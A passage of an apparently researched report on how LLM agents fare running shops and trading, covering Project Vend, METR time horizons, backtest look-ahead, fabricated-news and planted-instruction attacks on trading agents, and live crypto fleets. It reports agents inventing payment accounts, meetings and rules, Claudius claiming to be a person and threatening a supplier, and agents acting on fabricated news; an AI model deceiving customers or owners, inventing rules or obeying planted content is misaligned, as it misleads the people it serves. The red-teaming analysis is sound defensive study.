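Many errors also don't show in an agent's final balance. Andon says in its September post that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or demonstrably made one up. Agents can evidently earn thousands of dollars despite many small false beliefs, provided each one costs little. Some mistakes cannot be repaired even when the agent notices them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports from Andon's documentation that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found out that the company had closed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, evaluates parts of the agent's work separately, on the grounds that final outcomes alone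 reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Claude runs a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon's staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

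The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

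Claudius handed out discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Similarly, an agent with a faulty balance reading would go wrong again on the next turn after someone had fixed its holdings by hand.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees reminded it that it was a language model. It then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Claudius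 returned to normal work, but it had recovered by replacing one false belief with another that happened to be harmless. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode or why it ended.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also received a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considered these procedures among the most effective changes.

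Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about eternal transcendence for hours. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic noted that they shared many of the same blind spots. The same problem could arise when one copy of a model supervises another's trades.

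By December 2025, the business rarely had a losing week and had expanded to New York and London. Better tools and procedures may explain much of the improvement, since Anthropic changed them along with the model. Customers had also grown tired of haggling. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* became the customers, they talked the agents into financial ruin. Futurism lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among the purchases.

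Anthropic also kept a human check on the shop by withholding access to a payment interface, so that Claudius would always have to ask a person before buying anything. The improved profits therefore came from a supervised agent, and we can't tell from them how much it would have lost if its orders had gone straight through.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven machines, six models and more than $14,000 in sales, before costs. Petersson's 2026 talk, *Vending-Bench*, describes how Andon has expanded to running agents in real cafés, shops and radio stations, and how it uses their operating histories to build repeatable tests.

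### Who noticed the mistakes

In most of the documented recoveries, a person had to point out the mistake:

| Mistake | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash thinks its goods never came (simulation) | The agent, after more than 800 messages | It stocked the machine and resumed sales |
| Claudius gives a discount to nearly all customers | An employee | It agreed, then resumed the discounts within days |
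| Claudius claims to be a person | Employees | It invented an explanation and went back to work |
| Seymour Cash agrees to a contract fixing the price of onions for January | An employee who knew that US law bans such contracts | It cancelled the plan |
| Claudius offers someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | An employee | It withdrew the offer |
| Claudius announces that an employee has become chief executive | The people running the project | They gave the role back to Seymour Cash |

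The table can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. Anthropic wrote about the incidents that made good stories, which leaves out errors such as a wrong price that the agent corrected before anyone saw it. The staff were also trying to cause trouble, so the shop faced more deliberate deception than most businesses.

Still, the cases show why an agent's mistakes are more likely to be caught in a shop, where customers talk to it, than in a market. A customer who receives a wrong payment address or an absurd promise will usually complain. The other side of a bad trade has no reason to, and an exchange will keep accepting the same mistaken order as long as the account has enough money. In the onion case, neither agent had seen a problem, and the deal was stopped only because a colleague happened to know about a 1958 law.

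### Long tasks and long-running accounts

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI agents' ability to complete long tasks. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a skilled person eight hours. The model may finish much sooner, so the figure doesn't mean that it can run for eight hours.

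In May 2026, METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the strongest models had reached the limit of what its tasks at the time could distinguish. Its newest results appeared on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

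Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from The Information. A working week is well beyond 16 hours, but the May caution applied to the old set of tasks, so it doesn't automatically discredit the new figure. However, METR says in the full title of its update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

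Such a figure cannot be applied directly to a trading account, because a week of trading does not resemble a week-long METR task. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through one week's work, its chance of getting through six in a row would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, but that calculation assumes the two kinds of work are alike. A programming task has an end and usually a test that shows whether the program works. The agent can write bad code on Monday, see the test fail and replace the code on Tuesday, and only the final version counts. A trading agent's mistake on Monday loses money that day, even if the agent corrects it on Tuesday. A profitable week also does not show that the agent's decisions were good.

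Failures are also harder to undo in trading than in programming. A company can discard an agent's failed attempt at a programming job and try again, which makes a 50% success rate useful, but the owner of a trading account is left with the losses from a failed week.

Models do noticeably worse when nothing checks the answer automatically. In METR's update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tasks overstate what agents can do in practice because they favour clear-cut work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that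 agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

Naam's argument and the tests by METR and Epoch cover research and office work, not trading. But they make it harder to argue that an agent that can complete a week of programming must also be reliable in a market.

### False beliefs that the data support

Agents have become much better at handling long runs since 2025. Early agents lost a business over a delivery that was a few hours late, while the best current ones can keep a business running through a simulated year of dishonest suppliers and cancelled orders. A trading agent built on one of them is much less likely to email the FBI or abandon its job than one built on an early agent.

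In these tests, though, an agent that looked for the truth could usually find it. Haiku could have checked its storage again. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 that suspects a supplier of overcharging can ask another one for a price. None of the difficulties Andon lists for the new version involves a wrong reading of the agent's own stock or bank balance. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can deal with other people's false claims, but very little evidence about what it does when its own records are wrong.

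A fairly simple change to the simulation would test this. Starting in the middle of the year, the storage tool could report 40 cans of a drink when there are none. The agent might find out, because the machine would run out of that drink and sales of it would stop. Researchers could then measure how many days the agent took to notice and how much it had spent by then.

An agent managing a trading account may not get even that clue. Suppose its holdings, cash and trade history all come from one database that failed to record a purchase. The three records agree, so better reasoning about them won't reveal the missing shares. The agent would have to fetch its balance from the exchange, without any sign that it needed to. Vending-Bench's final balances and METR's time horizons don't measure how often agents make such checks.

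## What do late or false data do to a trading agent?

Besides its own records, a trading agent relies on headlines and prices, which may be accurate but out of date, or false. Late news can do harm before the agent places any orders, because it distorts the tests people use to decide whether an agent is worth running.

### A headline five minutes after the close

The US stock market closes at 16:00 New York time, and many companies publish their results after that. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, and at 16:05 the company reports higher profits than analysts expected. The next day the shares open at $105 and close at $105.20. An agent that reads the news and buys at the open makes 20 cents a share.

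A backtest, which replays a strategy on past prices, can wrongly pair the 16:05 headline with the 16:00 price if it matches headlines to prices only by date. The strategy then appears to buy at $100 on news that nobody had seen yet, and the backtest records a profit of $5.20 a share. Researchers call this error look-ahead.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how the timing of headlines affects trading results, using news about 56 large American companies from January to November 2026. The test used a simple rule with no language model, which buys a stock for a day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by date and ran trades from one close to the next, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% a trade, or $32 on $10,000. When Wang instead released each headline at the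 minute it was published and traded at the next open, the same rule lost 0.067% a trade, or $6.70 on $10,000.

The 178 headlines published after the close explain the gap. They appeared to earn 103.0 basis points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 each with the correct times. If each of them produced one trade, the other 266 trades in the flawed backtest lost about 15.5 basis points each, so all of the rule's apparent profit came from news that had not yet been published at the time of the trade.

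An owner who trusted the flawed backtest and made 458 trades of $10,000 each would expect to gain about $14,700 but would lose about $3,100. The agent would appear to be working properly during live trading, because every order would follow the rule correctly.

This mistake is easy to make and hard to spot. Wang planted four types of look-ahead in recorded runs. One type treated New York timestamps as UTC, which showed headlines four hours early. The benchmark's automatic check missed three of the four types in the 2026 data because it examined fixed dates, and none of them fell on the days when the agents made decisions, which was every fifth trading day. Once Wang moved the check to the decision days, it caught all 48 planted errors.

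### What the news was worth to the agents

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, lets language models trade while keeping the timing right. Each agent starts with $100,000 in pretend money and makes decisions after every fifth market close. Its prompt lists its holdings, the state of the market, price indicators for all 56 stocks, and up to three recent headlines for each stock. The agent can hold at most ten stocks, and in the main study it could not borrow or bet on falling prices. Orders fill at the next open, with trading costs.

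The agents traded a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models' training data probably covered the earlier years, so about half the runs hid company names and dates. The 91 runs used six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B.

An agent's return on its own says little about its skill. In 2022, a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. An agent that kept half its money in cash and the other half in that fund would have lost only about half as much, without choosing a single stock well. To separate skill from this kind of exposure, Wang fitted an equation to each run's daily returns:

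return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The four factors are the returns from holding the whole market and from favouring small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The b values measure how strongly the agent's account moved with each factor. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting what those exposures would have earned. If an agent picks stocks well, its alpha should be positive.

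None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is a weak test. A year of daily returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative: it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves little room for a general advantage in picking stocks. A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1% in the runs with hidden names.

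All five models that traded more than a few times preferred stocks with a high news score, which the benchmark calculated from the wording of recent headlines. But the score was almost unrelated to how the stocks then performed. Its rank correlation with a stock's return over the following five days, relative to the market, was 0.004, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the stocks in exactly the right order and 0 would mean no relation between the two rankings.

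Wang then took the headlines away from GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Over 18 pairs of runs, the average change in returns was −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to 2.7). In another 18 runs, each stock with news received another company's headlines, and the average change was −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to 1.1). Both intervals include zero, but the second allows for a substantial loss, so these runs don't show that news about the wrong company is harmless.

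With their normal headlines, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, so an owner reading those explanations could easily conclude that the news was helping. But the agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held after a bad headline, and 31.2% of such stocks when Wang hid the headlines. The agents apparently already had enough reason to sell from the stocks' prices.

Headlines did not help the two models avoid the 2020 crash either. Between the market's peak and its low, the agents with headlines lost 16.6% and those without lost 15.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only measurable benefit of headlines was that the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points smaller. Giving the agents the wrong companies' headlines did not measurably remove that benefit, so it probably didn't come from the information about each company.

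The study has one author and used one licensed news feed and one general prompt. The models were small or mid-sized, made decisions once a week, and had no tools or long memory. They followed instructions, such as a rule about holding cash, so disobeying the prompt doesn't fully explain the lack of profits. But the results are weak evidence about an agent that trades a thinly traded token within seconds of a post, partly because shares in large American companies are among the hardest to profit from using public news.

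### News about a move that has already happened

A language model can understand an article correctly and still be too late to profit from it. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Track or Follow?* using news about the 100 most heavily traded companies in the S&P 500. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate how each reported event would affect the company, on a five-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. They compared 27,556 ratings over 115 weeks with how the companies' shares moved relative to the market.

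The correlation between ratings and price moves was 0.119 over the day of the event and the day after, which is modest but far too consistent to be chance. It fell to 0.023 when price moves were measured from the first trade after the article appeared until the next day's close. The correlation for FinBERT, an older language model trained on financial text, fell similarly, from 0.094 to 0.004.

The main reason is that the articles came late. Of the earnings articles that Feng and colleagues could match to an official company filing, 72% appeared after the filing, typically about half an hour later. By then, traders who read the filing had already moved the price.

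Some articles also reported the price move. If a headline reports that a company's shares have dropped 8% after a weak forecast, a model will rate the news as harmful, and its rating will agree with the market because the headline already included the drop. Named outside contributors mentioned the move in 19.0% of their articles, compared with 0.6% for the news service's own desk. The correlation between the model's ratings and the price was 0.341 among articles that a text filter flagged as reporting the move, and 0.089 among the rest.

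Feng and colleagues chose their main test before looking at the results but added these timing analyses afterwards, so we can be less confident in the exact figures. Still, the drop is large and fits what Wang found with different models and a different method.

Wang's own data on the speed of the reaction are less conclusive. For the ten stocks with the most earnings and forecast headlines, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news within the first hour or so. An agent that then bought or sold and held until the next day's close made another 0.41% after costs, on average. Wang concludes that little of the move is left after an hour, but the results varied too much to distinguish that 0.41% from zero or to rule out a useful profit. Across all 56 stocks, the estimates were 0.54% for the first hour and 0.24% afterwards, and the 0.24% was also indistinguishable from zero.

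Agents can add delays of their own. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems, reports that the most widely used one, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. An order to limit losses can then arrive long after the price has passed the level that should have triggered it. At 5 times leverage, a 2% fall during those four minutes costs 10% of the account.

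Information may be current when the model reads it but outdated by the time the order reaches the exchange. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) studies this gap with artificial streams of events. Giving the model fresher information at the start did not keep its decisions correct if the facts changed before the decisions took effect. The paper suggests recording what each decision depends on, passing on relevant news for as long as the decision can still change, and checking the decision again before acting.

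*LiveTradeBench* (2025) seems to conflict with Wang's result. It had language models trade in live conditions and found that delaying their decisions systematically lowered their performance. If the agents had been guessing, a delay should have made no difference. But a delayed decision is also based on old prices and an old portfolio, whereas Wang removed only the headlines. Agents may therefore benefit from current prices but not from the news.

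Late but true news usually does limited direct damage to an agent that trades large stocks without borrowing, though false data can do much more. If the price has already adjusted, buying on the news is about as good as buying at random. The agent pays the trading costs and takes a risk its owner may not have wanted, but its next decision starts from a correct record of what it owns. At a cost of 5 basis points, 6,000 unnecessary trades of $50 each would cost $150.

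### Fabricated news

A fabricated report can push an agent into a trade it had no real reason to make. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this in about 10,000 single decisions on 15 American stocks, mainly with a simple agent built on GPT-4o mini. Fabricated news changed 62% of its decisions on average, while text that tried to give it new instructions changed 14%. The agent's job was clearly defined and included reacting to news, so it often acted on false reports but mostly ignored attempts to give it a different job.

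Wang and Saxena's 62% includes any change in the action or the number of shares, so buying 90 shares instead of 100 would count. They also allowed the model slightly more randomness in these tests than in the clean decisions used for comparison, so some answers may have changed by chance. But chance can't explain most of the effect, because planted instructions changed far fewer decisions. The resulting trades were large, committing an average of about $16,000 of the agent's $20,000 in the direction the false report suggested.

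Using a stronger model did not reliably help. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, did no better against fabricated facts than the older GPT-4o. Having several agents debate the decision did not help either, but a hierarchy in which one agent combined the others' reports lowered the share of changed decisions to 9%.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar contrast between false reports and planted instructions in their trading system. Planted instructions never got a targeted stock into the portfolio, but fabricated facts did in 22.5% of attempts and planted press releases in 31.5%. A fabricated report of a serious problem led the system to sell or halve an existing holding in 57% of cases. Ordinary code limited the consequences by ranking stocks using prices, accounts and other data that the false articles could not change. News could only add a stock that was already in the top 30. This limit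 held in every test, even though the false articles often misled the model reading the news.

This is consistent with Wang's finding that agents earned as much without headlines, because news can influence a decision without improving it. Wang's agents also chose among 56 stocks once a week, while Wang and Saxena's agent considered one stock at a time, so a single report could have more influence on its decision.

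These experiments test individual decisions or weekly portfolios that code keeps within bounds. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) followed whole accounts for a month in *TradeTrap*. They gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each and replayed October 2025 prices for about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index, with no trading fees. In the tool-choosing agent, the model decides which tools to use and when. The fixed-stage agent always analyzes, then decides, then places an order.

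Yan and colleagues then replaced some of the news with invented crises and breakthroughs, while leaving the prices unchanged:

| Agent and its news | Return | Largest holding, average | Largest holding, peak | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-choosing, no added news | 7.81% | 26% | 39% | 2.3% |
| Tool-choosing, real news | 11.59% | 43% | 80% | 4.7% |
| Tool-choosing, partly fabricated news | 5.26% | 41% | 77% | 4.9% |
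| Fixed-stage, partly fabricated news | 5.83% | 13% | 19% | 1.0% |

The tool-choosing agent made about $580 with real news, $391 with no added news, and $263 with fabricated news. Real news led it to bet more heavily on a single stock, at one point putting 80% of its account in one company, and the false stories did not increase that concentration further. The high return with real news therefore came with the risk of a large loss if the agent seriously misread something.

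The researchers also fed the tool-choosing agent false prices. The data listed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below their real values, and the agent bought both. A day later it received normal prices and sold everything. In a real market, the orders would have filled at the real prices, so there would have been no bargain.

On the third day, the agent's log listed nine Apple shares that it had supposedly sold. Yan and colleagues describe this as the model losing track of its own account, but the model may instead have believed a wrong record. The summary of that day's input mentions a portfolio record showing that some shares remained, and the log's cash balance of $3,353 roughly fits an account that had sold only Microsoft.

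### A false record of holdings

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave each agent a false reading of its holdings while keeping a correct record of its trades elsewhere. The reading always showed the tool-choosing agent as owning none of a certain stock and the fixed-stage agent as owning some.

| Agent | Recorded holding | Return | Average exposure, share of account | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
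| Tool-choosing | Correct | 7.81% | 75% | 2.3% |
| Tool-choosing | Always zero | 9.83% | 88% | 3.1% |
| Fixed-stage | Correct | 0.91% | 21% | 1.6% |
| Fixed-stage | Always positive | −61.02% | 647% | 92.0% |

The tool-choosing agent behaved like the imaginary $5,000 agent whose balance always reads zero. Its largest holding rose to 63% of the account, compared with a peak of 39% when its records were correct. The mistake made money because prices were rising that month.

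The fixed-stage agent made the opposite mistake. It kept selling shares it wrongly treated as its own, in an account that allowed short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and must buy them back later, so it loses money if the price rises. The agent owed more and more shares as the market rose, and the account ended the month with a little over $1,900 of its original $5,000.

Suppose an agent's record always shows ten shares worth $100 each, but the agent actually owns none. It wants to hold five, so it sells five, reads ten again, and sells five more. After 60 turns at a steady price, it owes 300 shares worth $30,000, six times its own money. If the price then rises by 10%, the agent loses $3,000, or 60% of its own money.

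Unlike repeated buying, repeated short selling brings in cash. In the example, the cash balance grows from $5,000 to $35,000 before the price moves, although the agent has earned nothing. Yan and colleagues likewise observed the reported cash rising while the account's value collapsed, so anyone watching the cash balance for signs of trouble would have seen it improve.

A real broker would probably have refused further short sales or closed the position before the exposure grew that large, so the 61% loss is a poor estimate of what the same fault would cost at a particular broker. It does show how large a loss an agent can make if nothing outside it compares the record with the actual account.

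False entries in the trading history did their damage more slowly. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues added made-up trades to the agents' stored history at intervals and left them there. The tool-choosing agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the fixed-stage agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%. Neither built up extreme exposure, but both planned around stocks they didn't own and missed gains elsewhere.

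### How much of this could be luck

Two runs of the same agent can end with different returns. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) explains that small numerical differences can change a model's answer even at a setting meant to remove randomness. One different trade early on can then alter everything that follows. Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how large this effect was for their agents.

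Other experiments give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. In Wang's benchmark, where runs lasted 217 to 253 trading days, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices in a run, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That was more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026. If such differences grow with the square root of time, as they do when many small random effects add up, the one-month equivalent is about 1.6 points. *EvolveTrade* (2026), which repeated one-month tests three times, reports standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.77 points, which suggests typical gaps of about a point or less.

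The 6.3-point difference between the runs with real and fabricated news in TradeTrap may be partly noise, although it looks too large to be luck by that measure. The agents in Wang's study kept about half their money in cash on average and could spread the rest over ten stocks, while Yan and colleagues' agent at times had nearly 80% of its account in one company. If a random difference led it to choose a stock that did 8 points worse over the month, that choice alone would lower its return by about 6.4 points. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is noise.

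The same caution applies to the 2-point gain of the agent that always saw its holding as zero. The rise in its largest holding is more convincing, because a false zero gives the agent a direct reason to keep buying.

Ordinary variation between runs is too small to plausibly explain the 61% loss. The result was almost 62 percentage points below the clean run's, a gap about twelve times the average difference between Wang's seeds over a much longer period. The cause is also visible in the account, where average exposure rose from 21% to 647%. But the size of the loss depends on the month. If prices had fallen, the same fault could have produced a large profit and left the account at even greater risk.

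### Why the fixed-stage agent failed differently

The fixed-stage agent seems to have handled false news better because its later stages kept positions small. Even when fed invented stories, it never put more than 19% of its account in one stock, and it left about 73% of its money uninvested on average. If a false report leads an agent to buy a stock that then falls 10%, the account loses 1.9% if 19% of it was in that stock and 7.7% if 77% was.

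Its return is much weaker evidence of resistance. Yan and colleagues describe the 5.83% it earned with fabricated news as close to its normal result, but the clean results they report elsewhere for the same agent are 0.91% and 0.99%. If the runs were otherwise comparable, false news raised its return by almost 5 percentage points. More likely, the runs differed in some other way or the agent was lucky. The researchers attribute its stability to its structure, since false stories still influenced its decisions.

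That structure did not protect against a false record of holdings. To rebalance a portfolio, an agent subtracts what it owns from what it wants to own and trades the difference. If its record of what it owns is wrong, correct arithmetic still produces a wrong order, and a fixed sequence repeats the mistake on every turn. A limit on the size of a holding also fails if it relies on the false record. The agent can owe several times the value of its account while its records show a modest position.

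In Yan and colleagues' experiment, both agents trusted false records, but the tool-choosing agent's record led it to buy in a rising market, while the fixed-stage agent's led it to sell short. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that fixed-stage agents are more vulnerable to corrupted records because they trust them blindly. A fair comparison would give both agents the same false holding in the same type of account. If its record had falsely shown no holdings and it couldn't borrow, the fixed-stage agent might have bought until its cash ran out and made a profit that October.

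## How have trading agents behaved in live markets?

Much of what is publicly known about language-model agents trading for ordinary users comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds and runs such agents. It has documented two fleets. In DX Terminal Pro, users gave agents real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to trade for three weeks in early 2026. In its successor, DXAP, most agents traded simulated money at live prices that summer. DXRG was studying its own products, and outsiders can't check most of its raw data. But the results are unflattering, and DXRG lists three earlier findings that it had to retract.

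### 3,505 agents trading real ether

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Each user deposited ether in a vault, a program on the Base blockchain that holds money under fixed rules. Users set five sliders to give their agent preferences such as trading activity and trade size, and could add written instructions. They could also pause the agent or withdraw unspent ether, but they could not choose individual trades.

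About every five minutes, the software sent the model current prices, the vault's holdings, the user's settings and the agent's recent decisions. The model then chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Every agent used the same open model, Qwen3-235B, and could trade the same 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on their popularity. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees. Code outside the model rejected orders that broke limits such as the maximum trade size.

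Agents that stayed active throughout ran more than 6,000 cycles, but most did not run that long. The fleet made 7.5 million model calls, an average of about 2,140 for each of its 3,505 vaults, so at most 1,250 vaults can have reached 6,000 cycles. Roughly one call in 25 led to an action on the blockchain.

### Invented rules and a misread payout

DXRG tested the system for about three weeks before launch, typically with around 2,000 agents at a time, and revised the prompt 24 times. It had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the reasons agents gave for 4,900 sampled decisions.

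In one test population, 57% of sell decisions cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Rule A". The prompt contained law-like wording, and the agents treated their own past decisions as precedents. This can lead an agent to repeat a mistake. Suppose an agent sells a coin because of an invented rule that no coin may exceed 20% of the account. The sale goes into the agent's list of recent decisions, and on later turns the agent treats it as evidence that the rule exists. Each time the agent sells $1,000 of a coin and buys it back, it pays about $45 in fees.

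DXRG removed the law-like wording, told the agents that earlier decisions were only context, and forbade them from inventing rules and thresholds. The share of sell decisions that cited a made-up rule fell to 3%.

Another failure came from the event's elimination rule. At intervals, the organisers eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When DOGPANTS was eliminated in a test, its price crashed, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holding the coin through the elimination could have paid more than selling into the crash. The prompt had described the crash more prominently than the payout, so the agents took the falling price as proof that their investment had failed. DXRG rewrote that part of the prompt to explain the payout first. In the affected test population, the share of ether invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. This change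 in behaviour doesn't show that the agents earned more.

Smaller changes to the prompt also had large effects. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents cited the fee in 3% of their reasoning. After DXRG moved it to the first paragraph, they cited the fee in 74%, and many stopped trading because of it. In another version, DXRG gave each activity setting a rough minimum for how often to do nothing. The agents treated these numbers as targets, and those on the highest activity setting traded less often than those on the middle one.

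Most of these errors arose in the operating layer, so testing the model alone would have missed them. The errors were also shared, because every agent received the same template and one badly placed sentence in it could mislead thousands of agents.

DXRG froze the prompt before launch, but the agents still invented rules. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports fabrication in 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% after three weeks. Among decisions to do nothing, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. The 3% figure covered only sales in a test population, so it isn't directly comparable, but it clearly describes the live event poorly. An agent that makes up a reason to do nothing pays no fees, though it can be left holding a coin while the price falls.

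### Half the stake for the median account

The median return was 0.492 times the stake, a loss of about half. Only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit. Yet in total, users withdrew 4,589 ether, or 92% of the 4,984 they deposited.

These figures can both be true because the median counts every vault once, however small, while the total depends mostly on the large ones. If nine users each deposit 1 ether and get back 0.49, and a tenth deposits 91 and gets back 87.6, the median return is 49% but the group withdraws 92% of its ether. Part of what agents lost also went to other agents in the fleet, because an agent that sold a coin near its peak received ether from those that bought it. Ether that users deposited and withdrew without trading would also push the total closer to 100%.

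Barton and colleagues call the 0.492 a "true return" without defining the term, and they don't break the results down by vault size, so there is no way to tell which of these explanations is right. If both published figures are accurate, users as a group lost about 8% of their ether while the typical user lost far more.

Fees may account for much of the group's loss. The agents traded about $20 million, which at 2.3% comes to $460,000 in fees. If ether was worth $2,000, that would be 230 of the 395 ether that did not come back, but only 4.6% of all deposits. Fees can therefore explain the median loss only if the typical vault traded much more, relative to its size, than the group did overall. At constant prices, an agent would have to swap its entire account about 30 times to lose half of it in fees.

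It is even harder to tell how much of the losses came from bad decisions. The papers don't report what a user would have earned by buying all 12 coins on the first day and holding them. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a vault lost half its value because its agent traded badly or because the coins it held fell.

DXRG reports that 99.9% of the orders that passed its checks settled successfully. That figure comes from its internal records and excludes the orders that the checks rejected. An agent can evidently lose half its owner's money even when all its orders settle correctly.

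Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 users who used only the sliders and strategy settings, not the chat, 41% made money. The concrete instructions may not explain the higher success rate, because users chose how to instruct the agent, and those who specify an exit price may know more about trading.

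### Five times leverage in calm and wild markets

DXAP agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price without expiring and let the trader use leverage. The data run from 8 June to 15 August 2026 and cover between 500 and 599 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at any one time. Most of them had $10,000 in simulated money. Six users also traded small amounts of real money, from $14 to $2,000 at a time. Nearly all active agents used the same model, qwen3.7-plus.

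A careful trader takes smaller positions when prices swing more. To see whether the agents did, Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by volatility, measured as the standard deviation of hourly price changes over the day before the purchase or short sale. The last column below divides the median loss by that volatility:

| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return | Loss relative to hourly move |
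|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 times | 0.7% | −0.11% | 0.34 |
| 0.49% | 5.0 times | 2.2% | −0.34% | 0.70 |
| 0.70% | 5.0 times | 4.6% | −0.45% | 0.63 |
| 0.94% | 5.0 times | 3.9% | −0.49% | 0.52 |
| 1.22% | 5.0 times | 3.6% | −0.55% | 0.45 |
| 1.75% | 5.0 times | 4.3% | −0.98% | 0.56 |

Median leverage was the same in every volatility group, and the correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. The median position grew from $3,500 in the least volatile markets to $5,000 in the most volatile. A typical hourly move was worth about $11 on a median position in the least volatile group and $88 in the most volatile. To keep the risk per dollar constant, the agents would have had to cut their leverage from 5 times to about 0.9 times, which would mean not borrowing at all.

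The last column suggests that the agents didn't make worse decisions in volatile markets, since the median loss relative to the size of the price moves shows no steady increase. The agents made much the same bets with the same leverage, but they lost more money because prices moved further. Liquidations explain only part of the larger losses. The median loss still rose from 0.085% to 0.536% after Barton and colleagues removed all the liquidated positions.

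Leverage mostly depended on how the user had set up the agent. Each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, and differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. When users specified a leverage in their instructions, the agents largely followed it. Requiring agents to state how close a position was to liquidation did not reduce the size of their trades.

Liquidation took the money set aside for that position, not the whole account. The 205 liquidated positions were 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the liquidated positions, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, buying what had recently risen, with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. This combination made up about 11% of all positions, and around 18% of its positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

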